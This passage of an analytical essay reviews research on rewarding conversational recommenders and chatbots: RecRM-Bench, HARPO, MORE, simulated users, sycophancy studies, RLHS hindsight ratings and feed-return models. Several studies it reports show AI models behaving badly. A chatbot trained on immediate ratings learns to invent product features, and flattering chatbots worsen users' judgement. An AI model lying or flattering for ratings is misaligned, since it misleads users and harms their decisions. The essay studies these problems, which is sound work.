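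The simulated users answered every question from the attributes of one target item and never got tired or changed their minds. The number of turns is also a rough measure of effort, since ten yes-or-no questions may be easier to answer than three open ones. Chu and colleagues say future rewards should include user satisfaction.

Some newer systems still use hand-designed rewards for individual steps. *Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) rewards questions that fill in missing preferences, searches that match the simulated user's tastes, and final acceptance, and subtracts a penalty for long dialogues. It uses these scores to search for good conversations rather than to train by reinforcement learning. A system can also save users typing by offering follow-up queries to click on. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level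 Credit Assignment* (2026) trains a model to suggest such queries, with rewards for predicted clicks, for suggestions that pass every item on a rubric, and for how many of the user's possible intentions the set covers.

### RecRM-Bench

None of the rewards for success and length would catch an invented restaurant if the user believed in it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RecRM-Bench*, address this with data from Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery, travel and other local services. Their benchmark has 1,073,779 entries for training and testing reward models on four dimensions:

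| Dimension | Entries | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8,422 | Whether the reply obeys the platform's rules on role, format, process, constraints, content and style |
| Factual consistency | 9,391 | Whether the reply invents an item or makes an unsupported claim |
| Relevance | 19,456 | Whether an item fits the request fully, weakly or not at all |
| User behaviour | 1,036,510 | What the user clicked or ordered |

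More than 96% of the entries concern behaviour. The other three sets are smaller because each reply has to be judged. For relevance, people labelled 2,000 examples and GPT-4.1 labelled the rest. Its labels matched people's on 77% of a separate sample. For instruction following, a language model took 2,000 replies that obeyed every rule and created versions that each broke one rule.

Zeng and colleagues train separate reward models for the dimensions, with two for behaviour. They combine the outputs as

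R = C_inst × C_consist × (α × R_relev + β × [R_relev > τ] × (R_rank + R_beh)).

C_inst is 1 if the reply follows its instructions and 0 if it doesn't, and C_consist is 1 if the reply is factually consistent and 0 if it isn't. The square bracket is 1 if relevance is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. R_rank measures how well the chosen items suit this user compared with the other candidates, and R_beh is the predicted chance that the user will click or order. All the R terms inside the brackets range from 0 to 1.

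The table uses invented settings of α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and τ = 0.5.

| Reply | R_relev | R_rank | R_beh | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Weakly relevant but tempting | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Relevant, with an invented detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The threshold prevents a popular burger restaurant from outscoring a sushi restaurant when the user asked for sushi. Without it, the burger recommendation would score 0.70 and narrowly win.

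The formula's usefulness is limited by the accuracy of the models that supply its inputs. The next table compares the accuracy of the trained reward models with that of the best general-purpose language model on each task.

| Task | Best general model | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 64.8% (LongCat-Flash-Chat) | 72.7% |
| Factual consistency | 67.3% (LongCat-Flash-Chat) | 70.7% |
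| Relevance | 79.3% (GPT-4.1) | 89.4% |
| Item ranking | 62.5% (LongCat-Flash-Chat) | 86.8% |
| Behaviour prediction | 47.8% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 77.8% |

General models were close to guessing when predicting individual behaviour, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.52, while the trained model reached 0.81. The trained model did much less well at judging factual accuracy. About 66% of the replies in the factual dataset contain no fabrication, so if the test set has the same mix, approving every reply would be right about 66% of the time. The trained model's accuracy is only about five points higher.

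The factual score can cancel the whole reward, so an accurate reply that the model flags as false gets 0, the same as a fabrication. These false alarms made up about 73% of the failures that Zeng and colleagues examined on this task. A policy could learn to avoid them by saying less about each restaurant, even when the details are true and useful.

The researchers then trained a recommender with 235 billion parameters, adding the rewards one at a time. The full set raised its behaviour score by 19%. Relevance contributed 7.8% and sped up training the most, while the behaviour reward added relatively little. Zeng and colleagues conclude that understanding the request comes first. That seems reasonable, but each reward's contribution depends partly on when it was added. The experiment also doesn't compare the gates with a weighted sum of the same scores, so the gain isn't evidence for this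 formula.

### Satisfaction or system quality?

The four dimensions in RecRM-Bench are not four dimensions of user satisfaction. The instruction-following rules come from the platform's prompts, and some concern formatting tags that a user might never notice. Factual consistency benefits users even when they can't detect mistakes. Relevance is closest to something users would report, but its labels come from annotators and GPT-4.1. The behaviour data are engagement signals.

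In the film assistant example, the formula would handle honesty well, because reply B would earn 0 if the factual model caught its false claim about reviews. But the formula has no term for effort, so reply A would lose nothing directly for asking several questions. It also doesn't include trust or whether an explanation is tiresome, except where the platform's style rules cover them.

The 19% gain was measured by predicting behaviour offline, without live users or a satisfaction survey, so it doesn't show that people liked the trained recommender better. To test that, Meituan could randomly assign users to recommenders trained with and without the extra rewards, then ask them separately about the match, the effort and the explanation.

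### Weights that depend on the conversation

*HARPO* (Raj, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model with four outputs, for relevance, diversity, satisfaction and engagement, and combines them in a weighted sum. As in ArmoRM, a small network sets the weights, here based on the conversation and the type of product. When a user states a clear preference, such as "I love action movies", the weight on relevance rises from 0.30 to 0.42. When a user wants to try something new, the weight on diversity rises from 0.20 to 0.31. After ten turns, the weight on engagement rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

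The last change could work against users. Someone still searching after ten turns may want an answer more than an engaging conversation, and HARPO has no score for the user's effort.

It is also unclear what the satisfaction output measures. Its training pairs mostly contrast a good reply with a worse one, made for instance by removing the recommended item or asking a model for an unhelpful response. The published loss uses only the weighted total, so it doesn't require the "satisfaction" output to represent satisfaction. However, Raj and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between this output and human ratings of satisfaction, which is fairly good evidence that it measures something useful.

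The full system was compared with several reduced versions on the ReDial film conversations. Recall@10 is the share of cases in which the recorded film appears in the top ten recommendations.

| Version | Recall@10 | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Full HARPO | 29.8% | 0.68 |
| Same weights in every conversation | 27.2% | 0.62 |
| One overall reward | 26.0% | 0.58 |
| No preference training | 24.6% | 0.55 |
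| No labels for reasoning steps | 23.4% | 0.53 |

The second and third rows are only indirect evidence for separate scores and flexible weights, because in both the researchers changed the system only after training, when it was choosing replies. A system built around four scores may do badly when reduced to one, even if a system trained on one score from the start would do well. The largest loss came from removing labels for reasoning steps such as "compare options", and those labels have little to do with how the reward is built.

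The ranking results are hard to interpret for another reason. Raj and colleagues say they ranked each correct film among 100 candidates, so random guessing would put it in the top 50 half of the time. They report that HARPO did so 50.2% of the time and that the other systems scored lower. The tests may have used more candidates than the description suggests.

The satisfaction scores come from HARPO's own reward model, so Raj and colleagues also asked three experts to rate 200 samples from each dataset. On ReDial, HARPO averaged 4.01 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.46 for GPT-4 and 3.43 for the strongest specialised system. These ratings are better evidence of quality than the model's own scores, but the experts were judging other people's conversations, and the researchers call for larger studies with users.

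### Correctness as a constraint

*One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that ByteDance tested with real customers. The system, called MORE, handles sales calls and customer service on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok. It doesn't recommend films or restaurants, but its goals can conflict in a similar way, because a fluent answer about a loan can get the interest wrong and a correct one can sound mechanical.

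Adding a reward for correct reasoning to the rewards for good language made both worse in ByteDance's experiments. It also made training less stable, with the standard deviation of reasoning accuracy rising from 0.030 to 0.073. MORE therefore separates the two in each round of training:

1. The model practises questions with checkable answers, such as recovering a hidden credit limit or calculating the daily interest on a loan of 10,000 yuan.
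2. The researchers freeze a copy of the improved model.
3. The model writes customer replies and trains on rewards for naturalness, coverage of the customer's needs and other qualities. A KL penalty keeps it close to the frozen copy.

Correctness acts here as a soft constraint, because the KL penalty doesn't check whether any particular interest calculation is right.

MORE also sets the weights in step 3 automatically. It measures how strongly each reward would change the model, ranks the n rewards from strongest to weakest, and uses

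weight = 1 − (rank − 1) / n.

With four rewards, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Using ranks prevents one extreme value from dominating. These weights help manage training but don't represent anyone's priorities, because a reward that would change the model a lot isn't necessarily one that customers care about.

Removing the automatic weights lowered the naturalness score from 1.65 to 0.97, and merging the two stages lowered the reasoning score from 1.55 to 1.39. The same language model that supplied most of the training rewards gave these scores. Professional annotators, who rated 241 replies from each of several systems, also preferred MORE.

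ByteDance then ran live tests for 14 days:

| Setting | Existing system | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up answers in a list of common questions | Satisfaction in a pop-up survey | +1.12% |
| Customer service | Same | Conversations passed to human staff | −1.83% |
| Sales calls | Follows a script | Purchases or sign-ups among all targeted users | +16.53% |
| Sales calls | Same | Purchases or sign-ups among users reached | +30.09% |

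Among these recommendation and dialogue systems, only the customer service system was tested with live users who then reported higher satisfaction. However, the test compared a modern language model with a lookup system, so an ordinary fine-tuned model might have done just as well. To test the reward design, Li and colleagues would need to compare MORE with a model trained on a fixed weighted sum, using similar customers for both.

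The sales figures are even weaker evidence of satisfaction. Some of the calls went to people who had left the app partway through an operation, and a persuasive caller can get someone to accept a loan that they later regret.

### Do automatic scores match users' reports?

Most researchers who study conversational recommenders can't run live tests, so they rely on automatic measures. In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) checked four measures against 467 conversations between real people and nine film recommenders. The users had reported whether they were satisfied or frustrated.

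The researchers ranked the nine systems by satisfaction and by each measure, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | What it counts | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | How often the top suggestion matches a film in a recorded dialogue | 0.07 |
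| Successful round ratio | Share of recommendation attempts that the user accepts | 0.32 |
| Success rate | Share of conversations with an accepted recommendation | 0.67 |
| Reward per dialogue length | Accepted recommendations divided by number of turns | 0.78 |

The low figure for Recall@1 is a serious problem because researchers often cite recall as evidence of progress. Recorded dialogues usually list only one correct film at each point, so a suggestion the user would have loved counts as wrong. The recall figures came from an earlier paper and covered eight of the nine systems, but researchers normally use recall this way too, as a substitute for asking users.

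The two best measures are close to the rewards that Chu, Wang and Wang used, which favour success and short conversations. It is less clear that accounting for length helps, because the apparent advantage of counting turns comes from two pairs of systems. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.78 means that the rankings agree on 32 pairs and disagree on 4, while a tau of 0.67 means that they agree on 30 and disagree on 6.

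Some systems in the satisfaction ranking are also nearly tied. The sixth and seventh had satisfaction rates of 8.1% and 7.9%, from about 60 conversations each. The nine systems include only five designs, most of which appear twice with different training data. The systems are also old by current standards, and the best satisfied only 52% of its users, so a measure that can distinguish between them may not distinguish between two good systems.

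The measures of acceptance depend on a language model that labels what users meant, and only 61% of the acceptances it marked were correct. Users can also accept suggestions from a system that has other problems. One system ranked fourth on reward per dialogue length but seventh on satisfaction. Some of its users said it made relevant suggestions but was slow, stubborn and prone to misunderstanding what they said.

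Bernard and Balog describe a more general formula that could include such complaints. It divides a weighted sum of benefits, such as relevant or surprising suggestions, by a weighted sum of costs, such as waiting time and mental effort. They tested it with only one benefit and one cost at a time, so they didn't have to choose the weights.

### Simulated users

Developers often use simulated users because training may take thousands of conversations. Bernard and Balog tested two simulators, an agenda-based one that follows rules for what to say next and a language model given a goal, such as finding a 2016 film with Nicole Kidman. Each simulator had 200 conversations with nearly every system. Bernard and Balog then ranked the systems by reward per dialogue length and compared this ranking with real users' satisfaction. The rank correlation (tau) was only 0.14 for the agenda-based simulator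 and 0.37 for the language model.

The agenda-based simulator gave its highest score to the system that real users liked least. The language model came closer, with an average error of 0.015 in reward per dialogue length, but the average score with real users was only about 0.018, so the error was nearly as large as the score itself. The language model was more reliable at comparing two versions of the same design, which may be enough for a developer choosing between minor changes.

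Simulated users also tend to accept recommendations too readily. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) identifies this bias and adjusts the simulator's instructions to produce more realistic rejections. If the simulator accepts nearly anything, a policy can earn a high reward by recommending immediately, and will learn too little about when to ask a question.

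Training a simulator on real behaviour helps it predict what users will do. In *AlignUSER* (2026), a simulator trained this way predicted a user's exact next action 51% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-4.1. The researchers also compared their simulator with 55 past A/B tests on a food platform. Those tests mainly measured the number of pages visited, so a simulator could reproduce their results without predicting satisfaction well.

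Errors can grow when a system trains on a simulator's replies. In *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, Xiang, Pan and Wei (2026) give the example of a simulator that wrongly infers that the user wants a comedy. The recommender narrows its list to comedies, the simulator responds to that list, and each turn moves further from what the user wanted.

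To address this, they train the simulator before the recommender. The simulator learns to write feedback, to predict the film the user wants and that film's attributes, and to judge whether a suggestion is the right one. This should make its replies more consistent with the target film. However, it learned to imitate feedback written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was given the correct film. The simulator may therefore learn to give clearer hints than a real person who doesn't yet know what they want to watch.

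## Do users still value later what they rate highly at once?

A user who rates a film suggestion before watching the film can only guess how good the suggestion was. Most advice has this problem. People can tell immediately whether a reply was clear or quick, but they can't tell whether a recommended restaurant is good until they have eaten there. Asking about more dimensions in an immediate survey doesn't help, because the user doesn't have the information yet. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which requires a way to measure or predict it.

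A user's later judgement can differ from the immediate one because the user has learned something, for example that a new television lacks a feature, or has changed, for example by growing tired of a genre. The remedies below mostly address one of these causes or the other.

### Flattering advice about conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. According to the researchers' 2025 preprint of the same title, one version of the chatbot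 was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed participants' answers on scales from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair covers apologising, trying to make things better and changing one's own behaviour.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
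|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. A reward model trained on the quality ratings would favour the flattering replies, which made people less willing to apologise.

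In the second experiment, half the participants believed a person had written the reply. They trusted it more and rated it higher than those who believed an AI had written it, but the reply changed both groups' judgement by about the same amount. A low trust rating is therefore weak evidence that a reply had little influence.

The third experiment is the most realistic but the hardest to interpret. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and the critical chatbot condemned participants whatever they had done, so some of the people it made more apologetic may have had nothing to apologise for. None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of each difference comes from flattery rather than criticism. The experiments show that people give high ratings to advice that worsens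 their judgement, at least where outsiders agree they were wrong. They don't show whether people later regret those ratings, because participants answered immediately afterwards.

Some evidence also suggests that users don't want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct one. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart.

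The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that is weaker.

Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one. People may like some validation but dislike more of it, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be near the level users like best. If so, training on ratings would push a chatbot only as far as mild flattery. That is less alarming than a steady increase, but mild flattery could still do harm in a family quarrel, which is quite unlike an investment task.

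### Ratings of disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly had a language model rate each conversation's *potential* to disempower. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion or writes every message the user sends to a partner.

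Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for instance when they sent a message the chatbot had written and then said "it wasn't me".

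The low ratings in that group are only weak evidence that users changed their minds once they saw the consequences, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one of the signs for identifying the group. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Ratings were still above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Some users in the December sample had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still held the belief. Asking for ratings later wouldn't necessarily correct this kind of error.

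These are correlations, and the people who press rating buttons aren't typical users. Sharma and colleagues also don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

They tested separately whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured disempowering replies, as users appeared to. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the ones the reward model scored highest. Picking from more replies didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, apparently hadn't learned the preference in the thumbs data, but it didn't counteract that preference either.

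### Rating advice after its simulated consequences

A rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards chatbots for making users too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects the rating after a simulated outcome:

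1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. For example, the customer discovers whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. A model playing the customer compares two such experiences, including their outcomes, and chooses the better one. This gives a preference pair, and the rest of the training is standard.

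The researchers also calculate the customer's true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

In an invented example, the chatbot claims that one of the televisions has 8K resolution, though none does. The customer is 90% sure that the claim is true, and expects a utility of 0.8 from buying the television if it is and −1 if it isn't. When the conversation ends, the customer therefore expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. An honest reply would have led to no purchase and a utility of 0, so the customer would rate the lie higher at that point. After the television arrives, the lie turns out to be worth −1, which is less than the honest reply.

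In simulated training, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that products didn't have. Satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. When the ratings were made with hindsight instead, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating.

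| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and might have picked the worse one. However, the participants were shopping to meet a requirement the researchers gave them, and they learned the outcome in the same session. The second rating therefore shows how people react when they discover a false claim, not how their views change over months of owning something.

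One objection is that the chatbot will learn from the simulator's mistakes. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator predicts outcomes without relying on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't earn a higher reward by making the forecast more favorable. They argue that this holds even if the chatbot's own underlying model does the simulating.

This answers the worry about manipulation well, but it doesn't deal with ordinary errors in the simulation. If the simulator overestimates how long cheap televisions last, the chatbot will earn more reward by steering customers towards them. The risk is small when the outcome depends on whether a product has a feature, but much larger for advice about leaving a job, where even the user's friends couldn't predict the result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated situations will need simulations that adapt to the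 context.

### Rewarding what a reply leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look less far ahead. They reward a reply for its expected effect on the rest of the conversation, which they estimate by having a language model play the user for a few more turns. The reward is the average, over several simulated continuations, of

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity.

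Task success compares the result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. Length counts the text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

Suppose a user asks for help with a personal statement. Reply A is a full draft, and reply B is a question about what the statement is for. The table gives invented averages for the simulated continuations.

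| | Task success | Length penalty | Interactivity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A: full draft | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reply B: question first | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Reply B would get no credit for task success if judged on its own, because it contains no draft. In simulated document editing, computing the same reward without any continuation produced a worse assistant, which suggests looking ahead helps.

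Wu and colleagues also had 201 online workers write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: a standard small language model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users finished 10.4% faster than those with the standard model and 15.6% faster than those with the model told to ask questions.

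Participants gave a rating every three turns. Ratings of the standard model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two assistants rose. An early rating can be a poor predictor of a later one, even within a session of about half an hour.

The user study doesn't isolate the benefit of looking ahead, because it didn't include an assistant with the same extra training as CollabLLM but without the simulated continuations. Asking more questions also has drawbacks. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the standard model, but it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90%. Some participants in the writing study also complained that it made them repeat information. All the ratings were collected during or just after the session, before participants could learn whether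 a personal statement, for example, had worked.

### Liking a feed and being drawn back to it

Feeds have one advantage over chatbots here, because platforms can see when people return over weeks or months. Kleinberg and colleagues' theory of impulsive choices implies that a long session may reflect either value or a lack of self-control. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the two using the timing of later visits. They assume that impulsive content draws people back strongly but briefly, while useful content has a weaker pull that lasts longer:

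return rate = base rate + sum over past sessions of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)).

Here s is the time since a session. The first term in the brackets is the impulsive pull and the second is the lasting one, so b₁ is larger than b₂. The size a₁ depends on how well the session's content matched a profile of the user's impulses, and a₂ on how well it matched a separate profile of their considered preferences.

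The table shows the extra visits per day that two invented sessions would cause, with b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 0.1. The clickbait session has a₁ = 0.40 and a₂ = 0.05, and the useful session has a₁ = 0.05 and a₂ = 0.40.

| Time since the session | Clickbait | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 0.140 |
| 1 day | 0.113 | 0.050 |
| 3 days | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| 7 days | 0.002 | 0.020 |

The clickbait session and the useful session each directly cause 0.45 extra visits in the long run, so a simple count of those visits would be the same for both. A measure of next-day return, like the one Meta's researchers used to compare survey questions, would give the clickbait session a higher score because the useful session does better only later.

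Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform can recover both profiles from enough data on visits. It can then rank items by the considered profile alone. On synthetic data, this gave users much more utility than ranking by engagement, but the researchers didn't test it on real people.

The model's weak point is its assumption that if something keeps bringing users back over time, they still value it. Habits can also bring people back, and the researchers say that they don't model long-term addiction, in which people may return whatever their experience was like. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) instead assumes that interest declines with extended use, so good recommendations can't keep increasing visits forever. But its goal is still to sustain engagement, which a user might not want.

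### Tastes that recommendations change

Samsun Knight's 2026 model in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* concerns users whose tastes change. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that people often need to hear an unfamiliar style several times before they enjoy it, and that they tire of it if they hear it too much.

A simple formula with this shape is enjoyment = 4f(1 − f), where f is familiarity on a scale from 0 to 1. A listener whose familiarity is 0.1 for jazz and 0.9 for disco would enjoy both at 0.36. A platform that measures only current enjoyment would treat the two genres alike, although hearing more jazz would increase the listener's enjoyment of jazz, while hearing more disco would reduce their enjoyment of disco.

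Knight describes two mistakes a platform can make. It may test new music for only a few weeks when tastes take years to develop, and so give up on it too early. It may also treat engagement as a fixed measure of quality and overlook the effect of its own past recommendations. Its predictions can then be very accurate while listeners are worse off than they could be, because it never observes how they would have responded to a different selection. In the model, moderate prediction error can help listeners by interrupting overplayed music and introducing new music, but too much error makes them worse off.

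Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that this result is theoretical, and a platform could add variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes. One test Knight proposes is comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones. Salvador also reports that a Spotify system designed partly for discovery increased listeners' discovery of new podcasts by up to 14.3%. The increase shows that people will try unfamiliar podcasts, but not whether they were glad months later that they had.

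### Whose later judgement should count?

Later ratings are better informed when the user has since learned a relevant fact, but they aren't always more accurate. The Claude users who adopted false beliefs would probably still have approved of their conversations a week later. RLHS also treats the user's preferences as fixed, whereas in Knight's model recommendations change them. Someone who has heard mostly one genre for a year may sincerely prefer it, but might have preferred another if the platform had played that instead. Developers can check later ratings against facts where there are any. For tastes, they could randomly assign people different recommendations and compare how satisfied the groups end up, though each group would still be judging by tastes the platform had helped form.

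A harder objection is that it is paternalistic for a provider to override what users want now for the sake of what they will supposedly want later. Sharma and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's can disempower people even when this is well intended. They also accept that users may rate disempowering conversations highly because they really do want to defer, which isn't always harmful. For example, a user might reasonably want someone else to write a difficult message.

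The strength of this objection depends on what the provider does. A chatbot trained with RLHS tells the customer that none of the televisions has 8K resolution, and the customer still decides what to buy. That hardly seems paternalistic. Ranking a feed only by inferred long-term value goes much further, because it could remove the comedy clips someone wanted after work based on a statistical guess about what they will value in the long term. The case for discounting an immediate rating therefore seems much stronger when the rating depends on a false belief than when it reflects a taste the provider disapproves of.

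Asking users is often a reasonable compromise. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users about how they are using the assistant, although they think immediate safety should come first when someone is in crisis. Similarly, a video app could let viewers decide on Sunday how many episodes it should offer them on a weeknight. It would still need a rule for what to do if a viewer tries to raise the limit that night.
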